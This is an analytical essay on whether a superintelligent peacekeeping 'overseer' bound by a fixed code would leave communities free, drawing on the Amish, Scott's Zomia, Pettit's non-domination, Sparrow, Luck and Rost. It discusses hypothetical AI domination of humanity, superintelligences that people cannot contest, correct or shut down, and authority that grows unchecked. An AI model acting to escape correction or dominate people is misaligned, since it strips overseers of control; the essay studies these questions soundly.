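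The drafters of a code might side with Douglas. A compulsory class like UniGov's, or a ban on uninformed permanent vows, could be fair to Amish children and still greatly harm their church, because Amish baptism is a vow for life. A code limited to grave dangers would not affect their schools. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, said he would have approached the case quite differently if the Amish practice had threatened public safety.

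The overseer's presence would do the Amish less harm, but still some. They do without cars, radios and household telephones partly to stay separate from the world. A sealed instrument in every barn, reporting each day to a machine that watches a whole star system, would connect their farms to the world more closely than a telephone would. Keeping the instruments at the edge of the settlement would help.

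The Amish would also have nowhere to flee. Their ancestors left Europe for Pennsylvania, and according to Elizabethtown College, they still consider whether the government is suitable when they choose a place for a new settlement. Under an overseer, the same code would apply wherever they moved. If a later vote turned the code against them, they could no longer follow the Dordrecht Confession's advice to escape persecution by moving to another country.

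An overseer that stopped armies would not affect Amish nonresistance, because there would still be plenty of bullies and thieves to forgive. It would weaken their separation from the world, though probably only a little if it watched from a distance.

### Growing food that nobody can tax

The mountains that run from central Vietnam to north-eastern India cover about 2.5 million square kilometres and are home to about a hundred million people from hundreds of ethnic groups. Scholars call the region Zomia, from a local word for highlanders. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, James C. Scott (2009) argued that many of these peoples descend from people who fled the valleys over the course of two thousand years to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war, and who then arranged their lives to keep the state away. The valley kingdoms regarded them as living ancestors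 who had not yet discovered rice paddies and Buddhism. In Scott's account, the hill peoples knew whom they were avoiding, whereas the people of North Sentinel Island may not understand what the patrols around them are for.

The hill peoples grew crops that were hard to tax. A valley kingdom lived on irrigated rice, which grows in permanent fields close to the people who tend it, so officials can easily count it and take a share. Cassava grows in poor soil with very little work. Soldiers can burn its leaves but not its roots, which a family can leave in the ground and dig up in the second or third year. Maize let the Hmong live above about 1,000 metres, where hill rice generally fails and tax collectors seldom went.

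Scott reads their politics the same way. A state needs somebody to give orders to, so the Lisu of northern Thailand satisfied officials by naming a headman who had no real power. Among the Kachin of Burma, some villagers deposed or killed chiefs who demanded labour and a thigh of every slaughtered animal, and then lived in tiny republics without hereditary rank. Shortly before Burma's independence, an official inquiry asked a chief of the Wa, another hill people, what kind of administration he would like, and he answered, "We have not thought about that because we are a wild people."

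Scott says this way of escape closed around 1950. Railways, all-weather roads, telephones and helicopters let governments reach places that had once taken weeks of climbing to reach. He concludes that people who want to be free must now tame the state, since they can no longer evade it. An overseer would eliminate any refuges that remain, because no mountain or swamp would slow it down.

Historians have challenged Scott's claim that the hill peoples fled the state. Victor Lieberman (2010), in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, agreed that the hill peoples had shaped their own societies, but he found the evidence for several of Scott's main claims weak, partly because Scott did not use Burmese-language sources. He also pointed to the interior of Borneo, where people moved their fields from place to place and spoke many local languages although no predatory state threatened them. Forests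 and steep slopes might therefore explain much of what Scott attributes to politics. Tom Brass, a scholar of peasant societies, objected that people usually went uphill because somebody had forced them off valley land, and that they were not safe from the state there. Scott concedes that the record before about 1500 is somewhat speculative.

These objections weaken the claim that a whole region organised itself around escape. They weaken less the evidence that some villages disliked being ruled and acted on that dislike. Some Kachin rebelled, and the Wa would not let anyone who was already rich hold more ceremonial sacrifices, in case he tried to become a chief.

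Even on Scott's account, though, the hill peoples wanted to avoid subjection but were still willing to deal with states. They traded eagerly with the valleys and sometimes sent tribute in return for good terms. An overseer that took no taxes, soldiers or labour, and that stopped the slave raids, would have given them most of what their ancestors had moved to the hills to get. They would lose much of that benefit if overseers also collected taxes, as Forethought tentatively suggests they might.

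### Chiefs who cannot command

The French anthropologist Pierre Clastres thought a society could be organized for the very purpose of having no ruler. He had lived among Guayaki hunters in Paraguay, and in *Society Against the State* (1974) he tried to explain why many South American peoples had chiefs whom nobody had to obey, which had puzzled Europeans since the sixteenth century. A chief was expected to give away his goods, settle quarrels and speak well, but if he gave orders, people ignored him or left.

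Europeans took this as a sign that these peoples had not yet developed a state. Clastres argued that they had organized themselves to prevent one, by giving the chief prestige and keeping power for themselves. He used the Apache leader Geronimo as an example from further north. The Apaches followed Geronimo to avenge a massacre by Mexican soldiers because they wanted revenge too. When he kept wanting raids after they had had enough, most of them stayed at home.

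Clastres's critics say that he generalised from a few peoples and understated the power that men held over women. But even if only some societies fit his description, those societies could keep only part of their ideal under an overseer. They could still prevent any of their own members from ruling the rest, and this might even become easier, since no ambitious chief could bring in a foreign army to support him. However, the overseer itself would be able to command them, so they could not live in a world where nobody had that power.

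The code could also take away some of their methods. Clastres argued in his later work that frequent war helped prevent states by keeping groups small and independent, but the code forbids war. It might also protect a chief from rebels like those who killed their chiefs in the Kachin hills. But Scott thinks that egalitarian Kachin villages more often began when a few families left a chief and settled somewhere else. People under an overseer could do that as long as there was spare land.

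Under a superintelligent overseer, people could therefore still live without taxes, conscription or a chief who gives orders, but they would have no refuge beyond the reach of every power, like the one the mountains offered at their best.

### Yielding without obeying

An overseer might have enormous power but claim no authority, unlike the Lisu headman, who had authority on paper but no power. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), defined power as the ability to make people comply by using or threatening force, and authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. If I hand my wallet to a thief with a gun, I am giving in to his power, but if I pay a tax because I think the government is entitled to it, even though I could safely evade it, I am recognising its authority.

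Wolff argued that nobody should recognise authority in this sense, because people have a duty to decide for themselves what is right. Someone who does a thing only because the state commands it has failed in that duty. This doesn't require people to break the law. A passenger on a sinking ship may judge it best to follow the captain's orders, because disobedience would cause chaos, without thinking that the captain has a right to his obedience.

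A philosophical anarchist of this kind could live under an overseer without giving up any of his principles. He would refrain from torture because he thinks it is wrong, and from building a forbidden machine because it is dangerous or because the overseer would stop him. But an anarchist who wants a world in which nobody holds that much power could not have that world under an overseer.

Designers probably could not avoid Wolff's objection by building an overseer that claimed no authority. Such an overseer would never tell people that they ought to obey, and would simply stop certain acts, as a sea wall stops the tide. Nobody thinks that a sea wall insults our judgement, but the people who wrote the overseer's code, and those who voted to amend it, would presumably think they were entitled to bind everybody else, which is itself a claim to authority.

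Wolff did allow one exception, for a society in which every citizen votes for every law, because each of them then obeys only his own decision. Forethought proposes that the overseers adopt a new prohibition when everyone votes for it, which comes close to this. However, the agreement covers only the people who voted, and only while they still agree, so it does not cover a child born the next year.

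The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known alternative to Wolff's view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that authority can be legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do better than they would by relying on their own judgement. A patient who accepts a pharmacist's dose is still a responsible adult. The overseer would know far better than any village which experiments could destroy the galaxy, so on Raz's view it could have legitimate authority over those experiments, though not over the village's marriages or schools.

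Wolff could reply that a responsible person should treat such knowledge as advice and ask for the evidence. If the evidence were too dangerous to share, people would have to follow the overseer on trust. Doing so seems reasonable if the overseer has earned their trust, but it is not the independence of mind that Wolff was defending.

### Islands without inspectors

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave communities alone much more than most liberals would. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a collection of islands in a sea of toleration. People may form and leave associations, and an association's authority depends on its members being willing to keep living under it. The common authority has no right to make these associations liberal. On this view, Wisconsin had no right to make Amish teenagers attend high school, and UniGov would have no right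 to send its teacher to a sect that did not want one.

Kukathas accepts that some associations would leave children without schooling, refuse medical care or punish their members harshly. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist philosopher, replied that the people who most need the freedom to leave are the least able to use it. A girl whose parents have taught her little and married her off young may have no means of leaving and no clear idea of where she could go.

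Kukathas answers in part that a central power strong enough to correct every local wrong could commit far greater ones. This is a powerful argument against real governments, but it has much less force against an incorruptible overseer that makes no mistakes. That leaves his belief that people should not have to live against their conscience, and Okin can fairly ask whether the girl has to live against hers.

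An overseer that only kept the peace between the islands would leave their variety untouched. Kukathas would find it harder to justify a ban on torture within an island, even if the victims wanted one. The book's larger ideal is a society that no single power controls, and any overseer would rule that out, however few rules it enforced.

### Peace as a warning sign

Some religious believers would object to a universal peacekeeper because it kept its promises. In *A Short Tale of the Antichrist* (1900), the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov imagined a brilliant and generous man who becomes ruler of the world, ends war and feeds everyone. He then offers each church what its members love best. Most of the clergy accept, but an old monk asks him to confess his faith in Christ, and the ruler can't.

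Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has applied this tradition to present-day fears about technology. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he discussed Solovyov alongside Cardinal Newman and the novelist Robert Hugh Benson. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he warned of government overreach and a one-world state. According to Au-Yeung (2025), he expects that people will face nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and that a world government will then form, promising peace and safety.

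Thiel's explanation of how this government would win support closely resembles the case for an overseer. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would take over by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. Forethought also argues for an overseer because of existential risk, and its nightwatchman would have more power than any world government in Thiel's sources.

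Fortune (2026) says that Thiel develops the argument with theological seriousness, but that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. His interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. A more serious problem is that if good conduct is a sign of the Antichrist, no protector could ever show that it isn't one. Solovyov's monk had a better test. He did not object to peace or bread, and he exposed the emperor by asking whether he put himself in Christ's place. An overseer that asked for no worship and gave no advice about how to live would bear little resemblance to that emperor.

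Theologians have had mixed reactions to the lectures. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, a hostile account that draws on the Austrian magazine Falter, says Thiel presented them to about twenty theologians at the University of Innsbruck and failed to impress them. When he spoke in Rome, Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* granted that technology could become a tool of total control and that a peace can conceal injustice, but objected that he treats a faith tied to human dignity as one side of a tension that somebody has to manage.

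Pope Benedict XVI, a theologian on whom Thiel draws, reached a very different conclusion about world government. His encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) called for a true world political authority, bound by law, that would leave to smaller bodies whatever they could do for themselves. A narrow code has something in common with that last condition, but Benedict meant an authority that people would run and could hold to account.

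Other believers reject universal peacekeepers but still live quietly. Jehovah's Witnesses teach that the United Nations is a beast foretold in the Book of Revelation. They refuse to fight or salute a flag, but they pay their taxes and obey ordinary laws. An older example is the three young Jews in the Book of Daniel who help govern a province of Babylon but refuse to bow to the king's golden statue, even when he has them thrown into a furnace.

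A faith that forbids people to worship an earthly protector or look to it for salvation would be unaffected by an overseer that wanted neither. But the overseer would rule out the hope that no single power will govern the whole world before Christ returns. People who held that hope would probably not feel that events had proved them wrong, because their scriptures say such a power will come. They might well win converts.

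## Sparrow's argument that a friendly superintelligence is still a master

People with no religious objection to a universal peacekeeper might still object to having a master. The ancient Romans thought that a slave with a kind owner was still a slave, and some modern philosophers have built a theory of freedom on that idea. If they are right, an overseer could make people unfree without doing anything to them.

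### The slave with a kind owner

Suppose a Roman slave's owner never beats him and lets him run a shop, choose his friends and go where he likes. On one common view of freedom, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the slave is free to do these things because nobody stops him. The Romans considered him unfree because he does them by his owner's permission, which the owner could withdraw at any time.

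Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, revived this idea under the name "freedom as non-domination". In *Republicanism* (1997), he set three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so arbitrarily, and can do so in choices the other could otherwise make.

Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a seminar at New York University, that interference includes removing an option, penalising it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Interference is arbitrary when it depends on the unchecked will of whoever interferes. The choices that matter most are a society's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. A slave's owner meets all three conditions even when he is kind. So does an employer who could sack a worker for her politics but lets her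 say what she likes at election time.

People can also suffer interference without domination. A man who drinks too much might give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tell her to return it only with a day's notice. If he begs for it at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with him, but she is following his own instructions, and he can have the key back a day later.

Pettit's rough test of this freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or flatter someone because of that person's power. He adds that people can be dominated without knowing it, so on his account a superintelligence could be the master of the North Sentinel islanders even if they had never heard of it.

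### From power to pets

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky told Life magazine that computers might one day take control. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, used Pettit's theory to argue that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. His argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they could not stop it.
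2. However friendly it was, it could interfere without regard to their interests, because only its own wishes would hold it back.
3. Whoever has such a power over people dominates them, even without using it.
4. People who are dominated are not free.

It follows that a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree, like the pets of a kind owner.

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, considers several ways a superintelligence's friendliness might preserve people's freedom. It might interfere only for their own good, but he thinks this would make it a benevolent dictator. It might also ask people what they want and listen to their reasons. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he argues that a government leaves its citizens free only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. As a last resort, that means overthrowing it, which nobody could do to a superintelligence.

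Engineers might even guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits this case pushes the republican idea of freedom to its limits. But he still thinks people would be unfree, because the superintelligence could "eat" them if it wanted to.

Sparrow concedes that people could stay free if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would really be an agent. He also warns that making its aims permanent would make any mistakes in them permanent too. He concludes that if AI research might lead to a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all.

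Forethought's provably limited overseer closely resembles the machine in Sparrow's concession, but it would be limited by the code rather than by humanity's interests.

### How much a fixed code changes

Sparrow's second premise, that a superintelligence could interfere without regard to people's interests, is the weakest of the premises when a fixed code binds the overseer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers have described dominating power as arbitrary, discretionary, or unlimited by the interests of the people under it. An exact code leaves the overseer no discretion, and a good one protects people's interests.

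In his later work, though, Pettit calls interference arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control it. The farmers don't control the overseer, so by this definition its power over them is arbitrary, however good the code is.

Still, the degree of domination depends heavily on what the code allows. Suppose an unbreakable charter, written by strangers, limits what the slave's owner may do. If it lets the owner sell him, he is still a slave. But if it lets the owner do nothing except stop him from murdering people, the owner is really a police officer whom nobody can dismiss. That is a serious fault in a police force, but it is far from slavery. A pet's owner decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it breeds. An overseer with a narrow code would decide no such things for people, so Sparrow's comparison with pets greatly exaggerates how dominated they would be.

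Pettit's account of the state helps show what domination remains. He thinks a state can dominate its citizens by keeping them in its territory against their will, by singling people out for special treatment, or by imposing whatever laws it likes on everyone. An overseer with an exact code could not single anyone out or make new laws. But it would keep everyone within its reach, since no probe may leave without a copy of it. Pettit doesn't blame any particular state for people having to live under some state, because history filled the world with states. The overseer would not have that excuse, since it would itself stop people from settling beyond its power.

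### A law of nature or a lifeguard

The speed of light stops people from doing many things they would like to do, and no vote can change it, but it doesn't dominate anyone because it isn't anyone's will. A provably limited overseer might seem similar, in that conquest under it would be as impossible as travelling faster than light.

Pettit distinguishes agents that make plans from agents that only carry them out. A town council works out how to respond to whatever comes up, while a team of lifeguards follows set plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. An overseer with a fixed code is more like the lifeguards. But Pettit points out that even lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An agent with only a few tasks can still be a master if nobody can challenge its judgement about when to perform them.

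The overseer is therefore most like a law of nature when the code leaves it nothing to judge. A rule that no fleet may enter another community's star system leaves it almost nothing to judge, but a ban on torture gives even an overseer that makes no mistakes some discretion over what counts as torture.

The comparison with nature also leaves out the overseer's strength. The overseer could crush any community, and only its design keeps it from wanting to. The Australian philosopher Morgan Luck, replying to Sparrow, points out that most people could never want to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. He is right that a machine can be an agent even if its design limits what it can want.

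Such a limit would probably not satisfy Pettit, however. A child is safe from strangers partly because most of them are decent, but on Pettit's account she is free because the law and her neighbours would restrain a stranger who wasn't. The overseer's design would be the only check on it, so people's freedom would depend on who controls the design.

### Who can change the code

If nobody can change the code, no living person dominates anyone through it, but nobody controls it either. Pettit allows that people can control a constitution merely by letting it stand, as long as they have some way to change it. Like a drinker who could never get his key back, the founders' descendants would have no way to change the code.

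If a small group can change the overseer's code, that group dominates everybody else through the overseer. A vote among all the communities would be much better, but it could still leave a minority at the majority's mercy. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for such cases. If the government builds a prison near a woman's home, for example, she should have good reason to think that she was merely unlucky, because a fair system would have made the same decision even if nobody in power disliked her. This requires citizens to have a roughly equal share in a system that really constrains the government.

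If billions of settlements voted to ban a dangerous experiment that the farmers enjoy, the farmers could accept that as bad luck. They could not accept a ban on government by village assembly in the same way, because such a rule could be aimed at them even if it applied to everyone. The tough-luck test therefore requires limits on what a majority may add to the code. Congress's plenary power over Native nations had few such limits. Forethought avoids the problem by requiring a unanimous vote for new prohibitions, so no community can be outvoted, but any one of them can block a rule that all the others need.

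Sparrow wants people to be able to overthrow whoever rules them, which would require a way to switch the overseer off. Giving the communities that control would make the overseer's protection less certain. Suppose a star system has 1,000 communities and any 900 of them can together switch the overseer off. The other 100 would then lose their protection whenever the 900 chose. Pettit could say that the 100 face only a possible future master, not an actual one, but that might not reassure them if the 900 had been building warships. If all 1,000 had to agree instead, a single community that liked the overseer could keep it running forever.

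### Whether the argument proves too much

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the American philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit's idea of domination makes everyone unfree everywhere. His reason, following Thomas Simpson, is that any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they all decided to. If being able to interfere is enough to dominate, all these possible groups already dominate you. Democracy would not help, because citizens strong enough to keep their government in check would also be strong enough to crush any one citizen. If Kolodny is right, the farmers were unfree long before the overseer arrived, and the problem Sparrow describes is not specific to superintelligence.

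Pettit replies that having a power is different from possibly coming to have it. Neighbours who have never thought of acting together are not an agent, so they have no power over anyone as a group. Drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no shared plan for attacking cyclists. A group dominates somebody when its members know they can count on one another. If someone walks into a café full of hostile racists, and each knows the others would back him up, they dominate her even if nobody says a word.

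Other republicans have a different answer. In *Replies*, a response to his critics, Kolodny reports Elena Icardi's argument that his objections don't apply to Dorothea Gädeke's version of republicanism. Gädeke holds that a mugger who happens to catch somebody alone doesn't dominate them, because no lasting social structure gives him his power. On her view, a permanent overseer could be a master even though a chance gang of neighbours would not be.

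Either answer protects Sparrow's argument from Kolodny, since the overseer actually exists, knows its own strength and needs nobody's help. But Pettit's reply also strengthens the case for the overseer. Without an overseer, the farmers' neighbours might be governments with fleets, and any government that could conquer the village would already dominate it, even after a century of friendship. Pettit himself expects domination to be widespread without laws to restrain the strong. The overseer could give a weak community one master that can do very little in place of several that might do anything. Sparrow leaves this gain out because he writes about superintelligence in general, not about one whose task is to keep the peace.

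Kolodny thinks the real evil is inferiority, which means that one person ranks below another. He argues that a state can't be anyone's superior in this sense, but the people who run it can. If no people control the overseer, his theory seems to imply that those who live under it have no superior. But Kolodny did not have a superintelligence in mind, and it might resemble a person much more than a state does.

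Pettit objects that inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, would disappear too easily. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's theory, Torvald could solve her problem just by being kind and regretting his power. But Nora would still have good reason to want the law changed, and the farmers would have the same kind of complaint about an overseer that never looked down on them.

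### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts much of Sparrow's reasoning but points out that it applies to God too. A perfectly good God with unlimited power and knowledge could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone Sparrow convinces should therefore hope that there is no God. Luck expects that many people would rather give up one of Sparrow's premises.

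Luck suggests giving up the idea that people should want to be as free as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity has grown rich and decadent with the help of a superintelligence. To protect their luxuries, people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. If the machine can never act against human interests, they destroy or enslave all other intelligent life, but a machine that can would stop them. Luck thinks the second machine is plainly better, even though it dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while a good superior can still step in for the right reasons.

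Luck also compares this with raising children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because children need a kind of care and intimacy that outsiders can't fully supervise. She concludes that parents should keep this power as small as possible rather than try to eliminate it. Luck uses the comparison only to argue that domination can sometimes be acceptable, not to suggest that adults are like children. He is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of superior.

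Luck makes a good case that some freedom is worth giving up, but he does not claim that people lose nothing when the right agent dominates them. The farmers could agree that the overseer is justified and still say they were freer before. His story about the aliens also supports a machine with narrower powers than the one he describes. A ban on conquest would be enough to stop the attack, so a code-bound overseer would do as well as one that intervenes whenever it thinks it should, and it would leave people far freer.

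The comparison with God leaves out why believers accept his power. Many of them think that God made them and has a right to rule them, whereas people would make the overseer. A believer can therefore consistently obey God and refuse to obey the overseer. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and leave home.

Luck quotes a remark from *Republicanism* in which Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends. Pettit was worried about human weakness and was not proposing government by machine. But a reliable overseer might well enforce a republic's laws more fairly than human police could. The overseer would fit Pettit's ideal only if citizens could still change those laws and dismiss it.

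### Rost's six criteria

Luck assumes that people couldn't control a superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether better institutions could help. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited constitutional task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate, so people formally have much more control over it than over Forethought's overseer. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job.

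He tests this arrangement against six criteria that he takes from political theory and research on AI safety:

| Criterion | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept its reasons? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where local bodies can't? | Fails; better institutions might help |
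| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Rost argues that ordinary checks on power work because rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Few members of a parliament could run a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor, and replace her if she explains her decisions badly. When a ruler is far more intelligent than everyone who supervises it, these checks tend to fail together, because they all depend on someone being able to judge what it is doing.

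He thinks better institutions might solve two of the problems. Several superintelligences could check one another, so that a single failure would not be fatal, and independent reviewers could enforce the limits of each one's mandate. He doesn't think institutions can solve the problem of legitimacy if the machine's reasoning is too complex for any human to follow, even if better tools revealed every step. He also doesn't think political theory can yet explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than oneself.

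Rost also describes how a limited authority could grow without trying to. Local governments see that it does its job well and vote to give it another, and then another. Each vote is democratic, but eventually the local governments have little left to do. This could happen under even the most reliable overseer. The code could forbid the overseer to accept new tasks, but it would then have to refuse help that people wanted.

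Rost's framework comes from a single-author preprint, not an experiment. He runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI. He acknowledges the objection that his criteria come from democratic and republican theories, so a superintelligence might be bound to fail them. He replies that real institutions get mixed results on the same criteria. Central banks, for instance, largely meet the accountability criterion. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they suit a machine.

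His argument about legitimacy is also less convincing for a very short code. Citizens could understand a ban on conquest and see for themselves whether anyone had invaded, even if they couldn't follow how the overseer had prevented it. They would have much more trouble when it stopped an experiment for reasons nobody could understand.

### Freedom from a master

Communities under a superintelligent overseer could not be free from domination in Pettit's full sense, because they could neither check the overseer nor dismiss it. Its good conduct would not change this, just as the owner's kindness did not free the slave. Sparrow is therefore right that people under an overseer would have a master, though an overseer with a narrow code would be much less like a pet owner than he suggests.

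Many people who say they want no master mean only that they don't want anyone to be able to bully them on a whim. A reliable overseer is compatible with this ideal as long as nobody can turn the code against them. It would even protect communities from being bullied by one another, since a village would no longer have to flatter a powerful neighbour.

### Main characters

People can lose their place in history even to someone who has no power over them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the Sysop, raised this worry in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), a post about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture is a rich, peaceful civilisation in which humans live beside the Minds, enormously intelligent machines that run almost everything.

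Yudkowsky begins with a passage from Banks's *Consider Phlebas*, in which the Culture can satisfy all but one of its citizens' demands from within itself. The novel goes on to name the exception, "the urge not to feel useless". Yudkowsky then asks whether readers who already had long life, good health and room to grow would want superintelligences created beside them, or would prefer to remain the main characters in the story of intelligent life.

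His worry is different from Sparrow's. Spartacus was a slave when he began to make history, but even if the Minds were servants whom any citizen could dismiss, they would still do nearly everything important better than people could.

*The culture novels as a dystopia*, another forum post, argues that the Culture treats its humans more like pets than independent agents. It says that even the humans who do the Culture's secret and dangerous work are there for show, because the Minds could build better agents. Banks offers a partial defence in *Look to Windward*, where climbers struggle for days up a mountain and find people at the top who have flown there for a picnic. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted the struggle. This defence works well for sport, but somebody who spends her life trying to end a famine wants the famine to end, and she wants her work to have made a difference.

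One reader who didn't share Yudkowsky's worry answered that he would welcome the new minds for the sake of variety, and that he didn't care who the main characters were as long as the story continued.

Most of this complaint does not apply to an overseer that does almost nothing. In a history of the farmers' first thousand years, it would appear in the chapter on their landing and hardly anywhere else, because the farmers would have got through the droughts, settled the quarrels and written the songs themselves. In a history of the Culture, the Minds would be on nearly every page. Yudkowsky's post follows an earlier one about building a superintelligence that is not sentient, which would make the overseer more like part of the landscape than a rival character.

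The other superintelligences that Forethought would allow might reduce people's role in shaping their own history much more than the overseer would. A community could refuse to build them, but its members might still feel insignificant compared with neighbouring communities that did.

The overseer would also take some of the most important events out of people's control. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one, which may have helped to prevent a nuclear war. Under a reliable overseer, nobody would save their people from a danger like that. It would be foolish to keep the danger so that somebody could be a hero, but a people that had survived only because of its own good sense would have had a larger part in its history. The farmers could also never decide to end the overseer's rule.

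A superintelligent overseer that does almost nothing only slightly weakens the ideal of people making their own history, because people have always done so within limits they did not choose, such as ice ages and the shape of the land. If the ideal also requires that no higher being exist, as Yudkowsky's question suggests, then even an overseer that never acts is incompatible with it.
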